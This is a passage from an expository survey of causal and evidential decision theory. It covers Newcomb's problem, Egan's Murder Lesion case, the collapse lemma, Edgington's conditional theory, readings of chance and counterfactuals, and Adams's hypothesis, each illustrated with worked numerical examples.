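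Suppose the agent facing the 99% predictor thinks she is equally likely to choose either way and that the box is equally likely to be full or empty. If she is certain that D is false, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she is certain that D is true, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Now suppose her credence in D is 10% and none of her other figures depends on D. The facts rule out one-boxing in half of the cases where D holds, so P(D | C) is 0.05 / 0.95, or 1/19. One-boxing is then worth about $526,000 and two-boxing about $475,000. In this example, one-boxing is worth more whenever her credence in D is above about 0.2%, so even someone who strongly doubts that the past determines her choices may have to one-box.

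Kment has to reject the simple dominance argument because, on his theory, the probability that the box is full can differ depending on which act one supposes to be possible. He keeps a dominance principle only for cases where that probability does not differ. This will not satisfy a two-boxer who thinks all that matters is whether she can affect the contents.

The values also jump. An agent might be certain that the unaffected facts give one of her options a chance of 0.99, then 0.999, then 0.9999. Throughout, one-boxing stays at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. When she becomes certain that the facts fully determine her choice, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that this is unsurprising, because her credence that the box is full, given that one-boxing is possible, also jumps, from 0.5 to 0.99. That explains the jump, but a critic who thinks that near-certainty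 and certainty should be treated similarly can still take it as a reason not to evaluate acts on the supposition that they are possible.

### Murder Lesion

In 2007, Andy Egan agreed with CDT about Newcomb's problem but argued that it fails in other cases. According to Fusco, Egan thought CDT tells agents to rely on their initial beliefs about what causes what, even when an act would give them reason to change those beliefs.

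In Egan's Murder Lesion case, Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred, a loathsome dictator. She wants to shoot only if she will hit him. She may have a brain lesion that makes people both more inclined to murder and worse at aiming. At the moment, she is fairly confident that her aim is good and does not expect to shoot.

Suppose her credence that she has the lesion is 0.2. Her credence that she will shoot is 0.4 given that she has it and 0.025 given that she does not. If she shoots, her probability of hitting is 0.1 with the lesion and 0.9 without it. A hit is worth +10, a miss −10, and not shooting 0.

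If Mary supposes interventionally that she shoots, her credence in the lesion remains 0.2. The probability of a hit is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74, and so

U(shooting) = 0.74 × 10 − 0.26 × 10 = +4.8.

Shooting is also evidence of the lesion. Her overall credence that she will shoot is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.1, and most of this comes from the cases where she has the lesion. Given that she shoots, her credence in the lesion is 0.08 / 0.1 = 0.8. The probability of a hit is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and so

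V(shooting) = 0.26 × 10 − 0.74 × 10 = −4.8.

CDT recommends shooting and EDT recommends not shooting. Egan's intuition is that she should not shoot, and many people share it.

Besides this intuition, he offers an argument based on how people should learn. When people learn something, they should normally conditionalize, which means adopting the credences they previously had conditional on what they learned. If Mary shoots, she will know that she has, so she can work out now how confident she will then be that shooting would result in a hit. Since that later credence will draw on more information, she should use it to evaluate shooting. Fusco connects this with Jeffrey's remark that a decision-maker should choose for the person she expects to be when she has chosen.

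A □→ S means "if A were done, S would hold". Gibbard and Harper's CDT weights the utility of A and S by P(A □→ S). Egan's argument supports weighting it by P(A □→ S | A), the credence in the same counterfactual given that the agent does A.

The argument is similar to the one for two-boxing, since in both the agent defers to a better-informed self. In Newcomb's problem, however, everyone who knows what is in the box gives the same advice. Mary must consult a different future self for each option, and each will wish she had chosen the other option. If she shoots, she will value shooting at −4.8. If she doesn't shoot, her credence in the lesion will fall to 0.12 / 0.9, or about 0.13. She will then think that she would have hit with probability 0.79, which gives shooting a counterfactual expected value of about +5.9.

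This instability can begin before Mary acts. If she becomes more confident that she will shoot, without learning anything else relevant to the lesion, she also becomes more confident that she has the lesion. Once she is more than 55% confident that she will shoot, U(shooting) falls below zero. Brad Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* treats Murder Lesion as a case of this instability and argues that it is not a counterexample to CDT. In *Intentions and instability*, Adam Bales argues that Egan's objection also fails if an agent's options are intentions rather than completed acts. Mary's options would then be to form an intention to shoot or not to form one.

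### The collapse lemma

Egan describes a value that is causal like U but sensitive to what the agent would learn by acting. Gibbard and Harper had already proved a result which implies that, on their account of counterfactuals, this value is V rather than the third kind of value it appears to be.

The proof assumes that if A □→ S and A are both true, then S is true. It also assumes that either A □→ S or A □→ not-S is true, so there is always a fact about whether S would be true if A were done. Some philosophers reject this second assumption for chancy events such as coin tosses.

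Now suppose that A is true. If A □→ S is true, then S is true by the first assumption. In the other direction, suppose that S is true. If A □→ S were false, A □→ not-S would be true by the second assumption, and S would be false by the first, which is a contradiction. So whenever A is true, A □→ S and S are either both true or both false. The lemma follows in three lines:

1. P(A □→ S | A) = P((A □→ S) and A) / P(A), by the definition of conditional probability.
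2. P((A □→ S) and A) / P(A) = P(S and A) / P(A), because A □→ S and S have the same truth value whenever A is true.
3. P(S and A) / P(A) = P(S | A), by the definition of conditional probability again.

Egan's weights are therefore the same as those in V, so each act has the same value under both theories. The table below shows this for Mary. Each entry is her present credence in a combination of what she does and what would happen if she shot.

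| | She shoots | She does not shoot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would hit | 0.026 | 0.714 | 0.74 |
| She would miss | 0.074 | 0.186 | 0.26 |
| Total | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

CDT uses the row total of 0.74. According to Egan's argument, Mary should consider only the column where she shoots, which gives 0.026 / 0.1 = 0.26. In that column, she would hit exactly when she does hit, so 0.26 is also her ordinary conditional probability of hitting given that she shoots.

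This is a problem for Egan, who wanted a theory that recommends not shooting in Murder Lesion and taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. By the lemma, the agent's credence that she would get $1,000,000 if she one-boxed, given that she one-boxes, is 0.99. A theory with Egan's weights therefore recommends one-boxing. Fusco notes that it is unclear how Egan could state a theory that gives both verdicts.

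The lemma applies only to the act that the agent supposes herself to perform. It does not imply that her later credences about a *rejected* act will match her earlier conditional ones. If Mary does not shoot, her credence that she would have hit is 0.714 / 0.9, or about 0.79, whereas her earlier conditional credence was 0.26. For the same reason, one-boxing has a counterfactual expected value of $10,000 for an agent who has two-boxed, although its earlier conditional expected value was $990,000. Once an agent has acted, but before she learns anything more, the counterfactual expected value of the act she chose equals its earlier conditional expected value, but the two values of a rejected act may differ greatly.

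### Chances, and two replies to Egan

One might hope to avoid the collapse by denying that there is always a definite fact about what would happen. David Lewis denied this and formulated CDT with counterfactuals about chances instead. Mary can then suppose that if she shot, the chance of a hit would be 0.1, or that it would be 0.9, even if there is no fact about whether her bullet would hit.

Let c be a hypothesis about what the chances are, and c(S) the chance it gives to S. Lewis's weight for S is the average

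Σ P(A □→ c) × c(S).

Fusco shows that the collapse happens here too. The proof needs only the weaker assumption that if A were done, the chances would either be c or not be c. Making the credences conditional on A, as Egan's argument requires, gives

Σ P(A □→ c | A) × c(S) = Σ P(c | A) × c(S).

The two sides are equal because, when A is true, the chances A would produce are the actual chances. If the agent's credences follow the chances, as Lewis thought they should, the right-hand side is P(S | A). For Mary, this is again 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. So rejecting definite facts about chancy outcomes does not save Egan's middle position.

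Fusco offers supporters of CDT two replies to Egan. One is to accept the collapse and conclude that Egan's value is not a third kind of value. Egan's argument is then the EDT reasoning they already reject in Newcomb's problem, expressed with counterfactuals, so they can tell Mary to shoot. Arif Ahmed argues similarly in *Smokers and psychos* that if CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, it is right about Egan's cases too. This reply is consistent, but it does not explain why Mary should ignore the credences she knows she will have.

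In reply, Fusco prefers to deny that the agent should have those credences. Conditionalization does not seem to work for every sentence a person can come to accept. Suppose someone has ruled out rain and then accepts that it might rain. Her credence in rain should now be above zero, but conditionalizing can never raise a credence from zero. Fusco suggests that counterfactuals about chances may be similar, and that a different rule should govern what an agent believes after acting. Under this rule, when the agent performs A, her new credence in S should be Lewis's average, calculated with the credences she had before the act.

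Under this rule, Mary's credence that she will hit stays at 0.74 after she shoots. She has no reason to expect to regret shooting, so the premise of Egan's argument no longer holds. But an onlooker who shared all of Mary's evidence and saw her shoot would conditionalize and give her a 0.26 chance of hitting. It is hard to see why Mary should be nearly three times as confident as the onlooker just because she fired the shot.

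Cantwell (2010) offers some support for a rule of this kind in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*. He describes cases in which a person can bring herself to perform the best act only if she updates by imaging instead of conditionalizing. But this is a practical reason for having certain credences, not evidence that they are accurate, and Mary wants to know whether she will hit. Fusco presents the second reply as only a start and concedes that the argument behind Egan's cases is hard to counter.

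### Edgington's conditional causal decision theory

Dorothy Edgington tried another way of combining causation with what an agent learns from acting. Mohajeri (2023), in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, explains that in 2011 she agreed with Egan that an agent should consider a conditional on the assumption that she performs the act. She also saw that on almost any interpretation of the conditional, this gives the ordinary conditional probability. Her solution was to replace the counterfactual with an explicit statement about causation. For an act A with possible consequences C, Mohajeri writes the value of A in this theory as

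Σ P(A brings about C | A) × v(C),

where v(C) is the value of the consequence.

Edgington tested the theory on a case in which smoking does not cause cancer, but a gene causes both. A long life is worth 10, a short one 0, and the pleasure of smoking adds 1. The probability of cancer, and so of a short life, is 0.6 given that the agent smokes and 0.2 given that she quits. Under EDT, the value of smoking is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5 and the value of quitting is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8. Under CDT, smoking is better by 1 because quitting does nothing to prevent cancer.

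Edgington wanted her theory to recommend smoking. She gave zero weight to a short life *as a result of smoking* and all the weight to a long life with smoking, so smoking has a value of 11. She gave zero weight to a long life *as a result of quitting* and all the weight to a short life without smoking, so quitting has a value of 0.

Mohajeri objects that these weights do not follow from the theory and depend on an arbitrary choice of question. We could ask instead about a long life as a result of smoking. Its probability is also zero, so all the weight would go to a short life with smoking, which is worth 1. If we also asked about a short life as a result of quitting, quitting would be worth 10, which would reverse the recommendation. Edgington told Mohajeri in an email that her calculation "is not a proper way of averaging the values of the different outcomes", though she hoped there was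 a proper way consistent with her other claims.

Mohajeri gives two arguments that any proper way of doing this leads back to EDT. One is about how finely we describe consequences. "A short life with the pleasure of smoking" includes the pleasure, which smoking does cause. If causing part of a consequence counts as helping to bring about the whole, then smoking brings about this consequence whenever the agent smokes and has a short life. Its weight is then 0.6, as in EDT. We can add some effect of the act to the description of every consequence, and adding details that the agent doesn't care about should not change an act's value. One could resist this argument by denying that smoking brings about a short life with pleasure when it causes only the pleasure.

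Mohajeri's other argument does not depend on that claim. If A happens and brings about C, then C happens, so Edgington's weight P(A brings about C | A) is never greater than the EDT weight P(C | A). The EDT weights add up to 1. If any of Edgington's weights were smaller than the corresponding EDT weight, hers would add up to less than 1, so the result is a weighted average of the consequences only if all her weights are the same as in EDT.

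Edgington could reply that an act's value need not be an average over everything that might happen, and should count only what the act brings about. An example from Kment shows why this reply is unattractive. An agent and another person each have a button, and the first press of either will cause the world to improve the next morning. The agent is certain that if she doesn't press her button, the other person will press theirs later. She doesn't care who causes the improvement. If only what an act brings about counted, she would have a strong reason to press. But the world will improve whatever she does, so pressing is worth no more to her than not pressing, as EDT and CDT both correctly imply.

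## Does it matter whether the predicted consequence is certain or only probable?

The traveller might say "If I take the train, I will be on time", which is a categorical prediction, meaning one that gives an action a single definite outcome. She might instead make a probabilistic prediction, which gives each possible outcome of an action a probability, by saying "If I take the train, I have a 0.9 probability of being on time".

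Any theory that can use probabilistic predictions can also use categorical ones. In the formula for either V or U, a categorical prediction gives one outcome a weight of 1 and every other outcome a weight of 0, so the expected value is the utility of that one outcome.

People often treat a likely outcome as certain, which can reverse a choice. Suppose the traveller could also take a taxi, which costs 15 and is certain to be on time. The taxi is worth 85 and the train 80, so she should take the taxi. If she rounds the train's 0.9 chance of being on time up to 1, the train seems worth 90 and she takes it instead.

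Rounding a probability p up to 1 overstates an action's value by 1 − p times the difference in value between the good and bad outcomes. For the train this is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is more than the taxi's lead of 5. The error shrinks as p approaches 1 but grows with the stakes. If being on time were worth 10,000, rounding 0.999 up to 1 would also overstate the train's value by 10, and she would again wrongly prefer it to the taxi.

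### Uncertainty without probabilities

An agent can be unsure what an action will lead to without having any probabilities in mind. In an example of Bonanno's, someone who feels unwell has been invited to a party. She may have a contagious disease or may only have slept badly, so she can't say whether she will infect other people if she goes.

In Bonanno's model, an agent can reject an action if she believes that another would turn out better whatever her surroundings are like. Under a more demanding rule, she also rejects an action if another would be at least as good in every case and better in at least one.

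These rules often don't settle the choice. Bonanno imagines a gene that makes smoking cause cancer, and only smokers with the gene get cancer. If an agent cares only about avoiding cancer, not smoking is better with the gene and equally good without it. But if she also enjoys smoking, then smoking is better without the gene and worse with it, so neither rule excludes it. She needs to know how likely she is to have the gene. In Edgington's case, a long life is worth 10, a short one 0, and smoking adds 1. With these values, smoking has an expected value of 11 − 10p, where p is the probability that she has the gene. Not smoking is worth 10, so she should smoke only if p is below 0.1. In Bonanno's example p is 0.7, which gives smoking an expected value of 4.

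Bonanno assigns the probability 0.7 to the agent's getting cancer on the assumption that she smokes, not to the sentence "If I smoke, I will get cancer". He reads that sentence as a material conditional, which is true whenever she does not smoke. If she were 90% sure that she would not smoke, the conditional would have a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97, mostly because she is unlikely to smoke rather than because smoking is dangerous. This problem doesn't arise in his model, because a deliberating agent has no credences about her current choice, so the conditional has no probability.

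### Two readings of one probability

Other philosophers give the conditional itself a probability, but they disagree about what the agent is unsure of. Suppose a bookmaker offers a bet that costs 40 and pays 100 if a coin lands heads. He will toss the coin only if the agent bets. She knows that its chance of landing heads is either 0.3 or 0.6, and thinks these are equally likely. She concludes that if she bets, the coin has a 0.45 probability of landing heads.

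On the definite-outcome reading, there is already a fact about how the coin would land if she bet, and 0.45 is her credence that it would land heads. Gibbard and Harper read probabilistic predictions in this way, as did Robert Stalnaker, whose theory of conditionals they used. The reading relies on a principle already used in the collapse lemma, conditional excluded middle: either S would hold if A were done, or not-S would. The counterfactual expected value of A is then

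U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × u(O),

where the sum is over the possible outcomes O, and u(O) is the utility of O.

On the chance reading, which is David Lewis's, the only definite fact is what the chance of heads would be. The weight on an outcome is then Lewis's average of the chances it might have, which gives

U(A) = Σ [Σ P(A □→ c) × c(O)] × u(O),

where each c is a hypothesis about the chances, as before.

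For the coin, the definite-outcome reading gives heads a weight of 0.45. A win leaves the agent 60 better off and a loss leaves her 40 worse off, so the bet is worth

0.45 × 60 − 0.55 × 40 = 5.

On the chance reading, the bet is worth 0.3 × 100 − 40 = −10 if the chance is 0.3, and 0.6 × 100 − 40 = 20 if it is 0.6. The average is

0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 20 = 5.

Both readings therefore recommend the bet, by the same margin.

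The results match because the agent's credence that the coin would land heads equals her expected chance of heads, a principle known as Skyrms's thesis. *Chances, Credences and Counterfactuals* (Bradley 2016) illustrates it with a coin that may be fair, two-headed or two-tailed, each with probability one third. The expected chance of heads is (0.5 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.5, so one's credence that the coin would land heads should also be 0.5. The outcome is certain under two of the hypotheses and a matter of chance under the third, but all three enter the average in the same way.

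In Bradley's formulas, the choice of reading is also separate from the dispute between EDT and CDT. Suppose the bettor tends to bet on good coins, so that her credence in the 0.6 chance is 0.8 given that she bets. Her conditional probability of heads is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54, and the bet has a V of 14. Its U is still 5 on either reading, provided that interventional supposition does not change her credences about the chances. Bradley finds this assumption attractive but doubts that it always holds. He thinks it might fail if an intervention were correlated with the factors that determine the chances.

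The two readings can recommend different actions when an agent thinks she has information about how a chance process will turn out. In *Letters from Long Ago*, Rabinowicz (2009) describes someone who is sure that an outcome has a chance of one half but has a hunch that it will happen. Suppose the bettor has a similar hunch and is 90% confident that the coin would land heads if she bet. On the definite-outcome reading, the bet is worth 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 40 = 50, while a calculation that uses only the chances still gives 5.

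Lewis did not apply his theory to such cases. In a 1982 letter to Rabinowicz, he imagined someone who could spend everything he has on armour before a battle. The armour would greatly increase his chances of surviving, but he has trustworthy news from the future that he will survive, which doesn't include whether he bought the armour. Lewis saw excellent reasons on both sides and had "no idea" what it would be rational to do. The equality holds for ordinary bets, where nobody has such news.

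### Is there a fact about how the coin would land?

In Stalnaker's original theory, a conditional is true when its "then" clause is true in the possible world most similar to ours where the "if" clause is true. He assumed that there is always exactly one such world. Lewis allowed ties, so a world where the agent bets and the coin lands heads may be just as similar to ours as one where she bets and it lands tails. In that case it is false that the coin would land heads if she bet, false that it would land tails, and true that it would land one way or the other.

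Gibbard and Harper's formula breaks down if there are ties. Gallow gives the example of paying $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. The buyer would lose either $99 or $100. But if it is false that she would lose $99 and false that she would lose $100, her credence in each should be zero. The formula then gives the bet a value of zero, which implies that she might as well take it. Cantwell objects that when the formula is combined with Lewis's conditionals, the answer also depends on how one describes the outcomes. The buyer is certain that she would lose at least $99, so the bet looks terrible if we count that as a single outcome.

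Stalnaker later dropped the assumption of a unique most similar world. In his revised theory, several ways of choosing the world can be acceptable, and a conditional is determinately true only if it is true on all of them. "If the agent bet, the coin would land heads" is then neither determinately true nor determinately false. Lewis objected that such a conditional is "flatly and determinately false" in a chancy world.

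Cantwell thinks Lewis is mistaken. It would be wrong to assert that a chancy coin will land heads if flipped, because nobody can know in advance how it will land. But if the coin is heavily biased toward heads, a person might reasonably guess that it will land heads. If it then does, the guess was correct, even though nothing settled its truth when the person made it. On Cantwell's account, the future in which the coin lands tails was possible at the time of the guess but no longer is, so it no longer counts against the guess.

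Lewis's letter narrows this disagreement. He considers a fair coin in a chancy world that someone will in fact toss and that will land heads. He accepts that if it were tossed, it would land heads, because both things are going to happen, but its chance of landing heads is still 50%. Cantwell's successful guess is therefore consistent with Lewis's view, and the two of them differ mainly over coins that nobody tosses.

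Stalnaker's revision also weakens the support for Gibbard and Harper's formula. As Gallow points out, someone can accept that the coin would land either heads or tails while denying that there is a fact about which way it would land. That is enough for conditional excluded middle but not for the formula, which requires one of the two conditionals to be true so that the agent can divide her credence between them.

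### The bet she declines

Suppose the agent turns down the bookmaker's bet, and he puts the coin away without tossing it. On the definite-outcome reading, either she would have gained 60 or she would have lost 40, even if she never finds out which. On the chance reading, the coin's chance of landing heads was either 0.3 or 0.6, so the bet's expected value was either −10 or 20, but there is no fact about whether she would have won.

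She still values the bet at 5, since she learned nothing about the coin by declining it. But the definite-outcome reading averages over possible outcomes, while the chance reading averages over possible chances. A friend who knew all the facts would value the bet at 60 or −40 on the first reading and at 20 or −10 on the second.

Rabinowicz suggests a position between the two, using "centered" chances, which depend on what happens after the choice as well as before it. If the agent takes the bet and loses, the centered chance of tails was 1, and the bet had an actual utility of −40. If she declines and the coin stays in the bookmaker's pocket, the centered chance is the ordinary one. This does not hold if someone tosses the coin anyway, as in a case known as Morgenbesser's coin. Since she does not know the future when she chooses, her expected value for the bet is normally still 5.

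This position implies that an act has a definite outcome if the agent performs it, but often only chances of various outcomes if she does not. In 1978 the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel was inclined to think that a reasonable view should treat the two cases alike. The difference is less strange than it may seem, because a toss produces a result only if it takes place.

### How much has to be settled?

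Gallow arranges the main versions of CDT by how much they assume is settled about an act the agent may never perform. Brian Skyrms, another of CDT's founders, belongs with Lewis. Skyrms preferred to start from the factors outside an agent's influence, but he thought those factors and the act together determine the chances. Sobel and James Joyce assumed less than Lewis or Skyrms did.

| Version of CDT | What is settled about an act | What this means for the bet |
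|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker; Gibbard and Harper | Its outcome | The coin would land heads, or it would land tails |
| Lewis; Skyrms | The chance of each outcome | The chance of heads would be 0.3, or it would be 0.6 |
| Sobel; Joyce | Possibly not even the chances | There may be no chance that heads would have |

Joyce imagines that you have one more child than you ever actually do, and asks what the chance would be of her growing up to be a dentist. According to Joyce, there is no answer, because nothing about the actual world makes one figure more reasonable than another.

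Sobel and Joyce's formula uses imaging, which models interventional supposition by moving the probability of each world the agent thinks may be actual to worlds where she performs the act. When there is a definite outcome, all of a world's probability goes to worlds with that outcome, and when there are only definite chances, the probability divides in proportion to them. In the coin case, the possibility that the chance of heads is 0.3 has a probability of 0.5, of which 0.15 goes to heads and 0.35 to tails. The possibility that the chance is 0.6 gives 0.3 to heads and 0.2 to tails, so the total for heads is again 0.45. Sobel and Joyce allow the probability to divide even when there are no definite chances. Gallow proves that, given suitable assumptions, their theory gives the same values as Lewis's when the chances are settled, and that all the theories agree when the outcomes are settled.

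When the chances are not settled, Joyce requires only that the weight on an outcome be at least the chance the agent expects it to have, counting cases with no definite chance as zero, and that the weight on its *not* happening meet the same condition. Suppose the bookmaker has many coins. The agent is 50% confident that he would use one with a 0.3 chance of heads, and 50% confident that there is no fact about which coin he would use or what its chance of heads would be. The weight on heads must then be at least 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the weight on tails at least 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so heads can have any weight from 0.15 to 0.65. The bet is therefore worth anything from −25 to 25. Her beliefs about the chances are no longer enough to determine whether she should take it, and she needs some further view about how likely heads would be.

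Lewis's middle position may be hard to maintain. He rejected the idea of a unique most similar world, but Cantwell notes that he seems to need something like it for chances. If a coin's chance of landing heads is 0.4 in one of the most similar worlds and 0.5 in another, then it is false that the chance would be 0.4 and false that it would be 0.5. The formula then fails just as Gibbard and Harper's did. Lewis assumed, though "not without misgivings", that the most similar worlds do not differ in this way. Brian Hedden, who favors definite outcomes, thinks anyone who doubts them should doubt definite chances too.

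### Testing a prediction by acting on it

The traveller can test the prediction "If I take the bus, I will be on time" by taking the bus. If she arrives late, the prediction was false. Demski, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, makes this a basic requirement on counterfactuals. His axiom is

C(A | B) & B → A,

where C(A | B) means that A would be true if B were. This is the same as the collapse lemma's other assumption. Demski's point is that such a counterfactual "sticks its neck out": when B is an action, an agent can perform it and see whether A follows.

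The axiom does not constrain a counterfactual about an action that nobody performs. A traveller who never takes the bus can keep believing it would have made her late, however punctual the buses are. Testing every such belief would be reckless, and Demski gives the example of a button that destroys the world. He suggests that agents should experiment only when the information is worth the risk.

Repeated experiments cannot settle some disagreements about counterfactuals. If an agent in Newcomb's problem one-boxes and finds $1,000,000, she has refuted the claim that one-boxing would pay her nothing this time. But she cannot also find out what two-boxing would have paid with the predictor's prediction unchanged. A two-boxer will say $1,001,000, while a one-boxer who accepts backtracking will say $1,000. Both answers satisfy the axiom, since each is about an action she didn't take. Demski therefore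 describes the axiom as weak enough to permit two-boxing, though he thinks rational counterfactuals must meet stricter conditions.

A single trial cannot refute a probabilistic prediction unless the prediction gives the observed result a probability of zero. If Bradley's coin lands tails once, it is not two-headed, because a two-headed coin is certain to land heads. The coin could still be fair or two-tailed, but between these two possibilities, the probability that it is fair falls from one half to one third, because a two-tailed coin was twice as likely to land tails.

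The bookmaker's coin is harder to test, because it could land either way whether its chance of heads is 0.3 or 0.6. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, when a coin of unknown bias lands heads, this is evidence that the next toss will too. Suppose the agent can repeat the bet with the same coin, and compare some possible results:

| Results so far | Credence that the chance is 0.6 | Probability of heads next | Value of the next bet |
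|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.45 | 5 |
| One head | 0.67 | 0.50 | 10 |
| One tail | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.9 |
| Two tails | 0.25 | 0.37 | −2.6 |

After one tail, the next bet is still barely worth taking, but after two it is not worth taking unless she values what she would learn from another toss. Even a long run of results does not rule out either hypothesis. Ten heads in a row are 1,024 times as likely if the chance of heads is 0.6 as if it is 0.3, but she should still give 0.3 a credence of about one in a thousand.

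On the definite-outcome reading, if the agent bets and the coin lands tails, then "If I bet, the coin will land heads" was false, although she was not wrong to give it a credence of 0.45. On the chance reading, suppose the chance of heads would be 0.6 if she were to bet. Demski's axiom then requires only that the chance is 0.6 if she does bet. She cannot observe a chance directly, so she has to estimate it from many tosses.

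## After the choice, is the counterfactual value just the earlier conditional value?

Just after the traveller boarded the train, the past conditional expected value of the bus and its counterfactual expected value were both 58. In 1975 the philosopher Ernest Adams examined a hypothesis that would make this match a general rule. He suggested that counterfactuals work as a kind of past tense for beliefs, so that "If that bird were a canary, it would be yellow" has the probability that someone gave, or could have given, to "If that bird is a canary, it will be yellow" on an earlier occasion.

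Bradley writes the hypothesis as an equation. Let t0 be the moment just before A either happens or fails to happen. Let P₀ be a person's credences at t0 and P her credences at some later time. Then

P(A □→ S) = P₀(S | A).

Her present credence that S would have held if A had been done is the credence she had at t0 in S given A. To turn this into a claim about expected values, we multiply both sides by the utility u(A, S) and add up the results for all the states:

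U(A) = Σ P₀(S | A) × u(A, S) = V₀(A).

U(A) is the action's current counterfactual expected value, and V₀(A) is its earlier conditional expected value. If Adams's hypothesis is true, the two are always equal, and a counterfactual judgement is a conditional judgement retained from before the choice.

### What the hypothesis explains

Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" but not "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". We now know that somebody killed Kennedy, so our credence that someone else did, given that Oswald did not, is close to 1. Just before the shooting, a reasonable person would have thought it very unlikely that someone else would kill Kennedy if Oswald did not. Adams's hypothesis says that the indicative goes by the present credence and the subjunctive by the earlier one. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*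 point out that Adams's own pair was about whether Kennedy would be alive today, but the explanation is the same.)

Edgington (2008), in *Counterfactuals*, adds that people can accept the subjunctive and doubt the indicative. Someone can be confident that if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, nobody else would have, but not at all confident that if Oswald didn't kill him, nobody else did. A theory on which the subjunctive makes a stronger claim than the indicative can explain why someone would accept the indicative and doubt the subjunctive, but not the reverse.

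The hypothesis also fits everyday regrets. In another of Edgington's examples, someone thinks that if she leaves before noon, she will be on time for her doctor's appointment. She gets distracted and doesn't leave. Later she says, with the same confidence, that if she had left before noon, she would have been on time. Similarly, a doctor who is 90% sure that Fred will be cured if he has an operation will say, after Fred declines it, that Fred would very likely have been cured. Sometimes a speaker openly reports an earlier belief, as the FBI director did when she explained why she had brought Jones in.

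Demski similarly takes counterfactuals in ordinary language to be conditional probabilities calculated from some standpoint other than the speaker's present beliefs. For "If it had rained, we would not have come", the standpoint is usually the speaker's own past. She now knows that they came, but before the trip she would have expected them to stay at home if it rained. When a past self cannot supply the standpoint, as with claims about times before the speaker was born, Demski suggests using a neutral judge, who knows what a reasonable third party would know but not the details of the case. However, he doubts that this account directly tells an agent which counterfactuals to use when choosing.

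### Jim and the ostrich futures

Bradley tests Adams's hypothesis on Jim, a canny investor who rarely loses money. At t0 Jim is deciding whether to invest in ostrich farming futures. An onlooker, who knows less about the market than Jim, suspects that it is a bubble. At t1 Jim has decided, but the onlooker doesn't know what he chose or how the futures have performed. At t2 she learns how they performed. The table shows her attitude to four conditionals, where "a packet" means a lot of money.

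| Conditional | t0 | t1 | t2, futures did badly | t2, futures did well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Jim invests, he will make a packet | Accepts | – | – | – |
| If Jim were to invest, he would make a loss | Accepts | – | – | – |
| If Jim did invest, he made a packet | – | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| If Jim had invested, he would have lost a packet | – | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

The onlooker can accept both t0 conditionals because she supposes the investment in two ways. If she learned that Jim was investing, she would conclude that she had been wrong about the bubble. If she instead supposes interventionally that he invests, she keeps her view of the market and expects him to lose money.

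We can put numbers on this. Suppose her credence that the futures will do well is 0.2. She thinks that Jim will invest with probability 0.9 if they are going to do well and 0.025 if they are not. Investing gains him 100 if they do well and loses him 100 if they do badly. Her credence that he will invest is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.2, so her credence that the futures will do well given that he invests is 0.18 / 0.2 = 0.9. At t0 she therefore calculates

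V₀(investing) = 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80

U(investing) = 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 100 = −60.

At t1 she has learned nothing relevant, so she should still think that investing would have been worth −60. Adams's hypothesis wrongly gives 80 because it reuses a credence that treated Jim's choice as evidence about the market. If she found out that Jim had not invested, her credence that the futures will do well would fall to 0.02 / 0.8 = 0.025, and the counterfactual value of investing would fall to −95.

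At t2, Adams's hypothesis fails for a different reason. Investing would have been worth −100 if the futures did badly and 100 if they did well. The hypothesis still gives 80 in both cases, because nothing the onlooker learns later can change a credence she had at t0.

The woman who missed her appointment could make the same discovery. In Edgington's continuation of the story, she arrives late, and the receptionist is surprised to see her at all because most of the trains have been cancelled. The woman now thinks she would have been late even if she had left before noon.

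Bradley concludes that until relevant news arrives, the past subjunctive matches the earlier subjunctive, and the past indicative matches the earlier indicative. The onlooker's −60 at t1 is the same −60 she had at t0 under interventional supposition. At t1 she would also still value the investment at 80 if she supposed evidentially that Jim had made it. The choice does not convert one value into the other. Adams came to think his hypothesis was untenable, or at best doubtful, as a general claim, and Bradley knows of nobody who defends it now.

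### The bus at t2

The traveller's two values for the bus differ once she learns how the buses ran. Suppose she learns at t2 that every bus that morning was punctual. Assuming one more passenger would not have delayed her bus, she would have been on time, and the journey would have been worth 100 − 2 = 98. If every bus was late, it would have been worth −2. The past conditional expected value is 58 in either case.

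The 58 was an average of 98 and −2, weighted by her earlier credences, and the news replaces it with one of those figures. Less complete news moves the value only part of the way towards one of them. If she hears only that 70% of the buses were punctual, the counterfactual value of taking the bus becomes 68.

If her train was on time, she gained 90 from it, 8 less than the bus would have given her. At t0, however, the train was better by 22. Both comparisons are correct because they are based on different information.

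### Past chances

Edgington notes that when we say something "was probable", we need not mean that anyone thought so. We can say that it was probable although nobody realized it, or discuss the dinosaurs' chances of survival. Someone who invested in a swindler's project will later say that she *thought* it was very probable she would make a fortune, not that it *was* very probable. In each case, the speaker is now judging what it would have been right to expect then.

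Brian Skyrms's account of counterfactuals has this form. It replaces the person's earlier credence with the earlier chance, which she estimates using everything she knows now:

P(A □→ S) = Σ P(c) × c(S | A).

Each c is a hypothesis about what the chances were at t0, and P(c) is her present credence in it. This is Skyrms's thesis, which earlier gave the bookmaker's coin a 0.45 probability of landing heads. Schultheis's *Counterfactual Probability* motivates it with the example of a 100-ticket lottery, in which someone who decided not to buy a ticket should be 1% confident that she would have won if she had bought one.

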